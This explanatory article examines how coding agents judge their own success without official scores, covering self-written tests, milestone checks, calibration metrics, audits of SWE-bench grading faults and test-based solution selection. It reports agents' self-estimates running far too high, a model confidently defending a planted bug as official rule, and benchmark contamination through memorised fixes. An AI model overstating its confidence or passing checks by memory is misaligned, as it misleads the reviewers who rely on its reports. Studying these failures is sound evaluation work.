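# How an AI agent can judge its own success when there is no official score: self-written tests, milestone checks and self-estimated probability

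## Judging one's own work when no score is given

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, such as reading files and running commands, and uses the results to choose the next step. Researchers who test agents usually learn afterwards whether the work succeeded because they have an official score, which is a verdict from outside the agent. In programming, this score often comes from tests that the agent never sees. In other tasks, it comes from checking the final state of the environment, such as whether a booking now exists in a database. Ordinary work seldom comes with an official score. For example, people who ask for a repair to a program do not usually have a finished set of tests for it.

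An agent with no official score still has to decide what to do next, so it relies on a proxy, a signal it uses in place of the score. The main options are tests the agent writes itself, checks of intermediate milestones, and its own estimate of its chance of success. How well each one replaces the score depends a good deal on the decision the agent has to make.

### A bug fix with hidden tests

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` searches for whole numbers x whose n-th power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. When p divides a, x = 0 is always a solution, but a user reported that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` did not return 0.

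This report is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the grading. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the repair, and it writes a patch, which is a change to the code. The patch counts as a success only if the changed code passes every test in two hidden sets, one that failed on the old code and one that passed on it.

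Suppose the agent adds two lines that return 0 whenever p divides a. It could keep working if some case still looks unhandled, discard the patch and retry from a clean copy, hand the problem to a person, or stop and submit. If it has produced five different patches, it has to choose one.

These decisions need different kinds of verdict. To choose among five patches, the agent only needs to rank them, though the best may still be bad. To decide whether to hand the work over to a person, it needs an estimate of how likely the fix is to be wrong, because someone has to weigh that risk against the value of the person's time. To decide whether to continue or retry, it needs a verdict on unfinished work, preferably one that identifies the fault.

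### Three substitutes for the score

The obvious self-written test for the SymPy bug calls the function with the user's numbers and checks that it returns 0. This requires an environment where the code runs and an expected result, which the agent here takes from the issue. A failing test identifies a case that does not work. But the agent based both the patch and the test on the same reading of the issue. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, warn that generated tests can share the misreading that shaped the patch, and that a test used to guide revisions no longer counts as unseen evidence. The two-line SymPy patch is right for every prime p, but for p = 8 the equation x³ = 0 has the solutions 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the patch finds only 0. An agent that never considered composite numbers would leave them out of both the patch and the test.

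The same job might have four milestones: reproduce the reported error, find the responsible function, get the reported case to work, and run the repository's existing tests without new failures. Somebody has to break the task up in advance, and each milestone has to be observable, but the agent gets feedback while it can still change course. A patch can pass all four milestones and still be wrong. The agent could instead just report what stage it has reached, which takes less work than a milestone check, but nothing outside the agent confirms the report.

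*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-estimate as a model's estimated probability that an agent built on the same model will complete the task, given the information available at the time. The paper asks for this estimate before, during and after the work. An estimate made beforehand can prevent a hopeless attempt. One made during the work could prompt the agent to stop early or ask for help. One made afterwards could help decide which patches need human review and which can be accepted without it.

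The estimate requires no expected result and no running code, so it can be used on tasks for which nobody can write a test. However, in experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, a reviewing agent took 12.7 steps and cost $0.23 per finished patch, or 23.4 steps and $0.52 when it was told to hunt for bugs. The larger problem is that the number can't be interpreted until someone has compared it with outcomes, and coding agents' estimates mostly turn out far too high.

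### How to measure a proxy

A pass/fail proxy can pass work that is wrong (a false accept) or fail work that is right (a false reject). The share of wrong patches that pass a test can be very different from the share of passing patches that are wrong, so it matters which denominator a paper uses.

The size of the gap depends partly on the base rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given set of tasks. Kaddour and colleagues measured a base rate of 35% for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified.

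For probabilities, researchers ask about two separate qualities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the tasks on which the agent states 70%, about 70% should succeed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). In the version that *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) gives for yes/no events, one sorts the estimates into ten bins and computes

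ECE = Σ P(i) · |o(i) − e(i)|

where P(i) is the share of tasks in bin i, o(i) the share of those tasks that succeeded, and e(i) their mean stated probability. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks successes above failures, regardless of the signal's actual values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a better estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

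The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

### Two forecasters

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 35 succeed. Forecaster A gives every task a 35% chance of success, while Forecaster B gives 90% to each task that will succeed and 80% to each that will fail.

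A is perfectly calibrated. All its estimates fall in one bin, where the stated probability and the observed success rate are both 0.35, so its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. Its Brier score is 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.2275.

B never ranks a failure above a success, which gives an AUROC of 1. Its probabilities are terrible. The tasks at 90% all succeed, a gap of 0.1 on 35% of the tasks, and the tasks at 80% all fail, a gap of 0.8 on the other 65%. That adds up to an ECE of 0.035 + 0.52 = 0.555. The Brier score is 0.35 × 0.1² + 0.65 × 0.8² = 0.4195, nearly twice as bad as A's. (The ECE also depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten, both of B's values land in the top one and the error shrinks to 0.485, though B has not changed at all.)

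Suppose these estimates decide which patches a human reviews. A review costs 1 unit and always catches a wrong fix, while a wrong fix that slips through costs 4. Skipping review has the lower expected cost when the chance of failure is below one in four, so patches with estimates above 75% skip it. With A's estimates, all 100 patches go to review, which costs 100. With B's estimates taken at face value, none do, and the 65 wrong fixes cost 260. But if someone has noticed that B gives its wrong fixes an estimate of 80% and raises the threshold to 85%, 35 patches skip review and 65 go to review, for a total cost of 65.

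| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.555 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.4195 |
| Cost at face value | 100 | 260 |
| Cost with the cut at 85% | 100 | 65 |

A manager can use A's estimates to predict how many tasks in the batch will succeed and decide whether the batch is worth running, but not to pick the tasks that need a person. A reviewer can use B's estimates to order a queue straight away, but can't apply a rule of the form "accept above 75%" until someone with official scores has worked out the right cutoff. Relabelling B's 90% as 100% and its 80% as 0% would reduce both its ECE and its Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't help A, because its estimates don't distinguish successes from failures. However, correcting B's estimates requires a sample of graded tasks, and the new cutoff may not work on other kinds of task. A has a similar weakness,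 since its constant 35% would be 25 percentage points too low on tasks with a base rate of 60%.

A study that computes AUROC over 100 different tasks can get a high value merely because the agent's probability estimates are higher for easier tasks. A high AUROC across tasks therefore does not guarantee that the estimates can rank five patches for the same bug, which an agent needs when choosing among them.

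### Errors in the official score

All of these measures assume the official score is correct, and the SymPy task shows why that is risky. The developers' change closed three issues and extended the function to composite numbers. The benchmark gives the agent the text of only one issue, but the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix the issue they were given and still fail the tests. It calls such tests wide because they check behavior outside the task description. Narrow tests require specific details of the developers' solution. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a valid fix that doesn't use that name fails with an import error.

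OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found material faults in 59.4% of them: 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests, and the remaining faulty tasks had other problems. Wu and colleagues note that this rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had trouble solving. But if one accepts the engineers' judgments, the sample contains about 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. That is more than the 5% to 10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

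The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on benchmark tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the issue did not explicitly ask for it. A pass on such a task may reflect memory more than skill. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

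OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, after estimating that roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so the true number could be higher. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the full set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Other tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers on the panel named low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete fixes, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding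 test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for incorrect patches that pass the official tests in SWE-bench Verified. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. A language model then wrote extra tests for code near each change that the old tests never reached. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and further tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

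It is harder to say how many of those 2,184 patches are really wrong. In Yu and colleagues' example from Django, the reference solution converts a database password to a string before passing it on. The official test tries only a string, so 25 patches without the conversion pass. The new test tries other types, and those patches fail. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention passwords that are not strings, so one could fairly call the new test wide in OpenAI's sense. Wu and colleagues report that the SWE-ABS team found new tests tied to the reference solution in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them. They also describe an earlier audit called PatchDiff, in which people examined 77 patches whose behaviour differed suspiciously from the reference and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

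Code that passes every automated test can still fail human review. In its 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared automated tests with manual review on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the patches and judged none of them ready to merge, though four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and only one had a fault in its core function. METR guessed that patches that passed the tests would take 26 minutes to repair on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the original human work.

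Fifteen patches judged by in-house reviewers are weak evidence, but the follow-up is much stronger. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from five models without being told where each came from. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a repository.) METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which suggests that human verdicts are noisy. After METR adjusted for that noise, the acceptance rate was still about 24 points below the test score, and roughly half of the passing patches would not have been merged. The reasons ranged from poor style to failure to solve the reported problem. The agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude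 Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't show what current agents could achieve with feedback.

METR also looked for the reverse error, mergeable patches that fail the tests, in a small, non-random set of failed patches, and found one for only 1 of 27 issues. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, probably partly because the two used different standards. If the tests reject a patch that works but is badly written, OpenAI counts that as a mistake, while a maintainer would agree with the rejection. An agent may therefore judge its chances quite differently depending on whether success means a patch that works or one that a maintainer would merge.

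### What faulty grading does to a study

Suppose the official score is wrong on a random 10% of tasks. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give the effect on discrimination when each label flips with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

A proxy with a true AUROC of 0.8 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74, Forecaster B's would fall from 1 to 0.9, and a worthless proxy's would stay at 0.5. The formula is exact only when successes and failures are equally common, and a direct count for B's 35/65 split gives 0.886. Random errors therefore make good proxies look worse than they are, but with enough tasks they do not favour one proxy over another.

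Faulty grading also distorts measured calibration by changing the base rate. False rejects lower the measured success rate and make accurate estimates look too high, while false accepts raise it and hide real overconfidence. The audits allow a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. If 30% of the tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used were broken, and a good patch was wrongly rejected on every one of them, GPT-5.2-Codex's real success rate would be 65% instead of 35%. The model's average estimate after the work was 73%, so even on this extreme assumption, bad grading might explain much of the overconfidence but not all of it.

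Errors that the proxy and the official score share do more damage. Santilli and colleagues show that when grading mistakes correlate with the estimates, AUROC becomes biased, which can reverse the ranking of methods. They studied question answering, where answer length influenced both the graders and some of the uncertainty measures. The same problem could arise in the Django task. Suppose an agent considers only string passwords, so it writes a patch for strings and tests it with a string. If the official test also uses a string, the patch passes both tests and the study counts the self-written test's verdict as correct, even though neither test checks other types. Contamination could also make self-estimates look more reliable than they are, since a model that has memorized the developers' fix may report high confidence on the same tasks that the memorized fix helps it pass.

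Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging over several graders where grading is approximate, and otherwise using tasks that can be checked exactly, in which they include code generation. An exact check may be possible for a short, self-contained function, but the SWE-bench audits suggest that it is not for bug fixes in large repositories. Much of the evidence on how coding agents judge their own work comes from such bug fixes.

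## What a passed self-written test is worth in theory

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug, and the fix passes every test the agent wrote for it. The probability that the fix is correct depends on three numbers: the base rate r of correct solutions, the share a of correct solutions that pass the tests (so the false reject rate is 1 − a), and the share b of incorrect solutions that pass them (the false accept rate). Errors in the official score would distort all three, but the calculations here assume that score is correct.

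### Bayes' rule for a passing suite

In a large batch of attempts, a share r·a is right and passes, while a share (1 − r)·b is wrong and passes anyway. Dividing the right passes by all passes gives Bayes' rule for this case:

P(right | pass) = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

Kaddour and colleagues measured a base rate of 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Suppose that 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones pass a hypothetical test suite. Of 1,000 attempts, 350 are right, and 315 of those pass. The other 650 are wrong, and 390 of those pass. A pass therefore raises the chance that a solution is right from 35% to 44.7% (315/705), but more than half of the passing patches are still wrong. A failure is more informative, since only 35 of the 295 failing solutions are right (11.9%).

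The rule is easier to use with odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after a pass = odds before × a/b

Here the odds rise from 0.54 to 0.81, because a/b is 1.5. If every right solution passed, the probability that a passing solution is right would rise only from 44.7% to 47.3%. Halving the false accept rate to 30% would raise it to 61.8%, so this suite would improve much more by rejecting more wrong solutions than by accepting more right ones. The base rate matters just as much. With the original suite, a passing solution is right 69.2% of the time on tasks where 60% of attempts succeed, but only 14.3% of the time on tasks where 10% do. An agent that trusts a pass equally on easy and hard tasks will be overconfident on the hard ones.

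### A second suite

Suppose the agent writes another suite of the same quality and the solution passes that too. If the two suites are conditionally independent, the result on one carries no information about the result on the other once we know whether the solution is right. The pass rates then multiply. Both suites pass 81% of right solutions and 36% of wrong ones, and the chance that the solution is right becomes

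0.35 × 0.81 / (0.35 × 0.81 + 0.65 × 0.36) = 54.8%

Each further independent pass multiplies the odds by 1.5. In the earlier review example, a patch could skip human review if its chance of being right was above 75%. Four passes would give 73.2% and five would give 80.3%, so the agent would need five. But only 59% of correct patches would pass all five suites, and the agent would reject the other 41%.

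If the second suite makes exactly the same errors as the first, every solution that passes one passes the other. The second pass then adds no information and the answer stays at 44.7%. In general, a second pass multiplies the odds by

P(pass second | right, passed first) / P(pass second | wrong, passed first)

so what matters is how the new suite handles the wrong solutions that the old one missed.

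### Retrying until something passes

Instead of writing more tests, the agent could discard any solution that fails and draw a new one. If each draw independently has a 35% chance of being right, it produces a right solution that passes 31.5% of the time, a wrong one that passes 39% of the time, and a failure the other 29.5%. The chance of ending with a right solution within K draws is

0.315 × (1 + 0.295 + … + 0.295^(K−1)) = 0.447 × (1 − 0.295^K)

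The chance that the agent accepts a correct solution is 31.5% with one draw, 40.8% with two and 44.6% with five, and it never exceeds 44.7%. Extra draws make the agent more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted solution more likely to be correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) prove in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that such a ceiling exists for any test that sometimes accepts wrong work, however much computing power the agent uses.

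Stroebl and colleagues also checked this on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems with extra hidden tests. They had models generate many solutions per problem, kept those that passed the original human-written tests, and graded them with the extra tests. Passing solutions from weaker models were wrong more often, and several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern even if the false accept rate is the same for every model, because a lower base rate of correct solutions makes a passing solution less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well, which may also be true.

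Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retrying worse than the simple calculation suggests. In Stroebl and colleagues' model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, with each attempt succeeding 87% of the time, and 42% are hard, with each attempt succeeding 13% of the time. Every correct solution passes the tests, and so do 25% of wrong ones. A solution that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, that falls to 58%, and on the third, to 42%. Each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of passing solutions are wrong.

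An agent that doesn't count its failed attempts won't notice when further attempts start to lose value on average. If the penalty for a wrong submission equals the reward for a right one, this happens by the third attempt, even ignoring the compute used. In the experiments on HumanEval, with a penalty four times the reward, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in the main comparison.

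These experiments used human-written tests, and the analysis assumed that the tests never reject a correct solution. A self-written suite can be worse, because it may contain a wrong expected result, which makes correct solutions fail and solutions with the matching mistake pass. On that task a is smaller than b, so a pass is evidence against the solution, and retrying until something passes selects for solutions with that mistake.

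### Why code and tests fail together

Shared mistakes are also a problem in N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Separate programmers write versions of the same program, and a majority vote decides each output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that if the versions contain different mistakes, the vote can still be correct when one of three versions is wrong. Suppose each of three versions fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 0.03% of inputs. If they all fail on the same inputs, the vote fails on 1%, which is no better than using a single version.

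Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether 27 versions of a program, written separately from the same requirements, failed independently. Jack Ganssle, who edits the newsletter The Embedded Muse, reports that each version went through a million tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the one problem they had set. Supporters of multiversion programming objected, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested the statistical independence of failures. The result doesn't make extra versions useless, but it means that nobody can simply multiply their failure rates to estimate how often they will fail together.

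Those programmers shared little more than a set of requirements. An agent's code and tests also share one model, one context and one reading of the task, which is how the SymPy patch and its test could both miss composite numbers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a study of agent-built software, calls this a common-mode failure, in which the program and the tests go wrong on the same inputs.

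A second test suite can add little if it's based on the same misreading of the task as the first. Suppose the false accept rate is still 60%, but half of the wrong solutions come from misreading the task and always pass, while the other half contain ordinary slips and pass 20% of the time. Then 52% of wrong solutions pass both suites, instead of the 36% that would pass if the suites' errors were independent. The chance that a solution is right rises from 44.7% after one suite to only 45.6% after two, compared with 54.8% under independence. Passing a third suite based on the same misreading lowers the chance to 43.8%, because that suite rejects a tenth of the remaining right solutions and none of the misread ones.

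Even if a different model writes the tests, they may repeat the code's mistakes. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted bugs that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular industry and asked four AI reviewers to find them without a specification. One bug swapped the fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Anthropic's Claude missed it in all five runs and defended the swapped values as the official rule, so a test written by Claude would probably have expected them too. OpenAI's Codex also missed it every time, while Google's Gemini caught it every time. All four reviewers missed a medical coding rule in every run. The study used five hand-picked functions, and two of the reviewers ran on Claude models, so the results show that shared blind spots exist but give little evidence of how common they are.

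Sion and April ran a larger, pre-registered study on three small services with 46 seeded faults. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests, which detected 85.1% of the faults on average. The same model in a fresh context wrote tests first from the specification alone and then with access to the code, and detected 95.4%. The fresh context did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34. A verifier running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also detected 85.1%, so changing provider brought no gain. However, one pair of models is not enough to separate the effect of the provider from the effect of ability.

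This was not evidence of shared misreadings, however, because the builder's programs passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs. Its own tests were incomplete. In the service for documents and payments, for example, the builder correctly tied certain request keys and page markers to the user but never tested this. In all five runs, its tests missed both seeded faults that tied them to the login session instead, while the fresh verifier caught them in 6 of 10 cases. A fresh context therefore helped even when the original reading was right. How much it helps when the reading is wrong is still unknown, because the builder never misread anything.

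### Choosing among many solutions

A suite rejects a correct solution if even one of its tests has the wrong expected result. If each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a suite of 50 rejects about 40% of correct solutions. Similarly, Sion and April found that only 0.7% of the fresh verifier's tests were actually invalid, yet its evidence blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after they allowed for a fault in their own test software. An agent with several candidate solutions can therefore be better off comparing their results than requiring one to pass every test.

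The table below is an example from *B⁴* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The task is to return the sum of two numbers. Solutions 1 and 2 are right, and tests 4 and 5 expect wrong answers, but the agent sees only which tests each solution passes.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Solution 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
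| Solution 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Solution 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The simplest rule, MaxPass, picks the solution that passes the most tests. It picks solution 3, which is wrong.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, also use the agreement between solutions. One model writes all the solutions and all the tests, and CodeT groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests. It then scores each group as

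score = number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass

Solutions 1 and 2 together score 2 × 3 = 6, solution 3 scores 1 × 4 = 4 and solution 4 scores 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT picks the right group. The method assumes that solutions and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that two wrong solutions rarely behave the same way by chance.

With the OpenAI model code-davinci-002, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. On much harder competition problems, the share rose from 0.7% to only 2.1%. The model is old, but researchers still compare new methods with CodeT. For example, *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes a CodeT baseline with up to 500 generated tests per problem.

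B⁴ replaces the product with a Bayesian score. For each group, it supposes that the group's solutions and the tests they pass are right and that everything else is wrong, then asks how well this explains the table. It assumes that right solutions all pass the same tests, that solutions and tests are independent samples, and that each pass or failure depends only on whether that solution and that test are right. The score multiplies four Beta functions, where B(p, q) = (p − 1)!(q − 1)!/(p + q − 1)! for whole numbers:

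score = B(n₁ + 1, E₁ − n₁ + 1) · B(n₀ + 1, E₀ − n₀ + β) · B(nₓ + α, N − nₓ + 1) · B(n_y + α, M − n_y + 1)

Of the N solutions and M tests, nₓ solutions and n_y tests belong to the group. The other solutions pass n₁ of their E₁ runs on the group's tests and n₀ of their E₀ runs on the remaining tests. The second factor penalises a group if treating it as correct implies that many wrong solutions pass wrong tests, which Chen, Hong and colleagues found to be rare on HumanEval. The last two factors favour large groups. The settings α and β control the strength of these preferences, and both are 10 in the example.

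For solutions 1 and 2, the other two solutions pass 3 of 6 runs on tests 1 to 3, and 3 of 4 runs on tests 4 and 5. The score is

B(4, 4) · B(4, 11) · B(12, 3) · B(13, 3) = 1/140 × 1/4004 × 1/1092 × 1/1365 ≈ 1.20 × 10⁻¹²

| Group | Tests passed (MaxPass) | CodeT score | B⁴ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions 1 and 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² |
| Solution 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Solution 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

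If one of the three groups must be right, dividing each B⁴ score by their total gives solutions 1 and 2 a probability of about 91%. That number is a poor basis for deciding whether to submit, because B⁴ assumes that at least one solution is right. It therefore can't detect when all of them are wrong and a person should take over. CodeT and MaxPass also return a winner from any set of candidates, even when all of them are wrong.

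### When agreement misleads

Chen, Hong and colleagues prove when the simpler rules work. MaxPass becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, provided that wrong solutions don't always pass them. With a fixed set of tests, it becomes less reliable as the number of wrong solutions grows, because each one could by luck pass as many tests as the right solution, or more.

CodeT can improve with more solutions, but only if correct solutions are common enough. In the long run, each group's score is proportional to its share of the solutions multiplied by the number of tests it passes. Suppose 20% of solutions are correct and pass three tests, while 16% share one mistake and pass four. The relative scores are 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 for the correct group and 0.16 × 4 = 0.64 for the wrong one, so as more solutions are drawn, CodeT becomes almost certain to pick the wrong group.

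B⁴ did better than both rules in simulations and on solutions and tests from five models, with the largest gains where right solutions were scarce. But it has no special protection against a shared misreading. If the table had two more solutions with the same mistake as solution 3, CodeT would score the wrong group 3 × 4 = 12 and the right group 6. B⁴, with the same settings as before, would score the wrong group about 6,800 times as high as the right one. Its formula treats each of the three wrong solutions as separate evidence, even though all three may come from one misunderstanding that also produced tests 4 and 5.

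### Selection rules as estimates of correctness

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) treats these rules as different ways to estimate the probability that a solution is right. The estimate can come from code, as the share of the model's solutions that behave the same way, or from tests, as the share of the model's tests that the solution passes. CodeT multiplies a code estimate by a test estimate. In the original table, half of the solutions behave like solution 1, which passes 60% of the tests, so it gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Solution 3 gets 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. These are the CodeT scores of 6 and 4 divided by 20.

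A model is "code-test calibrated" if, for a given solution, the share of the model's solutions that behave the same way equals the share of its test suites that the solution passes in full. This differs from the calibration of stated probabilities, and it doesn't guarantee correctness. A model that misreads a task the same way every time could have both shares at 100% for a wrong solution.

Menet and colleagues also distinguish hard estimates, which count only identical behaviour or complete passes, from soft ones, which give partial credit. They prove that with m test suites, the soft estimate of how similar two solutions are has a signal-to-noise ratio at least m² times that of the hard estimate. This makes the soft estimate much steadier when an agent can run only a few tests, but it can still favour the wrong solution. In the table, solution 1 agrees with solutions 3 and 4 on two of five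 tests each, and a soft version of CodeT gives it 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. Solution 3 gets 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48 and is chosen.

Soft rules mostly did better in the experiments, which used ten solutions and ten test suites per task. On quantum programming tasks, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 42.0% of the time with random selection, 51.3% with hard CodeT and 54.1% with soft CodeT. On the difficult tasks of BigCodeBenchHard, the corresponding figures were 37.2%, 37.3% and 38.2%. Soft MaxPass also beat B⁴. This does not necessarily contradict the theorem against MaxPass, because the theorem concerns a growing number of wrong solutions, and ten candidates may be too few for the problem to appear.

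The paper also sets a limit on how much an agent can gain by repeatedly revising its code after running its own tests. Write the total expected shortfall from the best solution over T rounds as

shortfall ≤ β·√(T·Γ) + T·Δ

β is a constant (unrelated to the setting in B⁴), Γ measures the uncertainty that running code can remove, and Δ is the average loss that remains because the task description doesn't settle what the user wants. The first term divided by the number of rounds shrinks towards zero as the rounds increase, while Δ stays the same. The proof assumes that the model tries each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is best, given the results so far. It also assumes that the reward visible in the tests is independent of the hidden remainder. This is a strong assumption because the remainder is defined as whatever the tests leave out.

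Menet and colleagues estimated Δ by comparing revision based on the official tests with revision based on self-written ones. For Qwen3-235B, the gap after ten rounds was 30.7 percentage points on BigCodeBenchHard, 16.1 on the quantum tasks and about zero on LeetCode puzzles, whose descriptions usually include example inputs and outputs. For MiniMax M2.7, the gap was 5.3 points on SWE-bench Verified. Adding a description of the official tests to the quantum tasks raised revision's gain from 3.2 to 7.1 points, although the description also gave the model part of the answer key.

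Some of the gap must come from poor tests, not ambiguity. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.1 revised well with official tests but hardly improved with their own, even though the descriptions were the same.

An agent can estimate Δ without an official score by checking how often its late solutions behave differently from one another. The estimates were 27.1% on BigCodeBenchHard and 11.7% on the quantum tasks, fairly close to the measured gaps. Menet and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the user for clarification when the value is high. A low value is harder to interpret, because the solutions will also agree if the model consistently misunderstands the task.

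### The missing numbers

The formulas here cannot give the real values of a and b for an agent's tests. Even exact values would not be enough to interpret two passes, because the result also depends on how the suites' errors overlap. The two suites in the earlier example each pass 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. Depending on the overlap, between 80% and 90% of right solutions pass both, and between 20% and 60% of wrong ones do. The chance that a solution with two passes is right could be anywhere from 41.8% to 70.8%. Multiplying the success probabilities of successive milestones has the same problem.

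Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Coding agents fail often enough that researchers can count how many wrong solutions pass one suite and how many pass two. Researchers need official scores to identify the wrong solutions, and the counts may not hold for another model or kind of task.

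## Experiments on the tests a model writes for its own code

To count how many wrong programs pass a model's own tests, researchers need problems with known answers. They mostly use short programming exercises that come with hidden tests and a reference solution, a program they trust to be correct. The hidden tests show whether the model's program is correct. To check the model's tests, researchers run them on the reference solution. Any test that the reference solution fails must have a wrong expected result or an invalid input.

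### Reflexion's false accepts

Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) built *Reflexion*, an early agent that used self-written tests to improve its code. GPT-4 writes a function and a few tests, then runs them. If the function fails, GPT-4 writes a note about what went wrong and tries again. It submits the first version that passes. This raised the share of problems solved from 80% to 91% on HumanEval but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP.

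Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Reflexion stops at the first pass, so it never repairs these wrong programs. On both benchmarks, a failed test was an unreliable sign that a program was wrong. About 40% of the programs that failed on HumanEval were correct, and about 59% on MBPP.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, point out that Reflexion also checked programs with the hidden tests before repairing them. An agent doing ordinary work has no access to such tests, so Reflexion's gain on HumanEval may overstate how much self-written tests can help on their own.

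### Right programs and wrong tests

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of loop without the hidden tests. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B each wrote a program and ten tests per problem, then revised the program if any test failed. In one version, the model received only the message that its program had failed. In the other, it also received the input, the expected result and the actual output.

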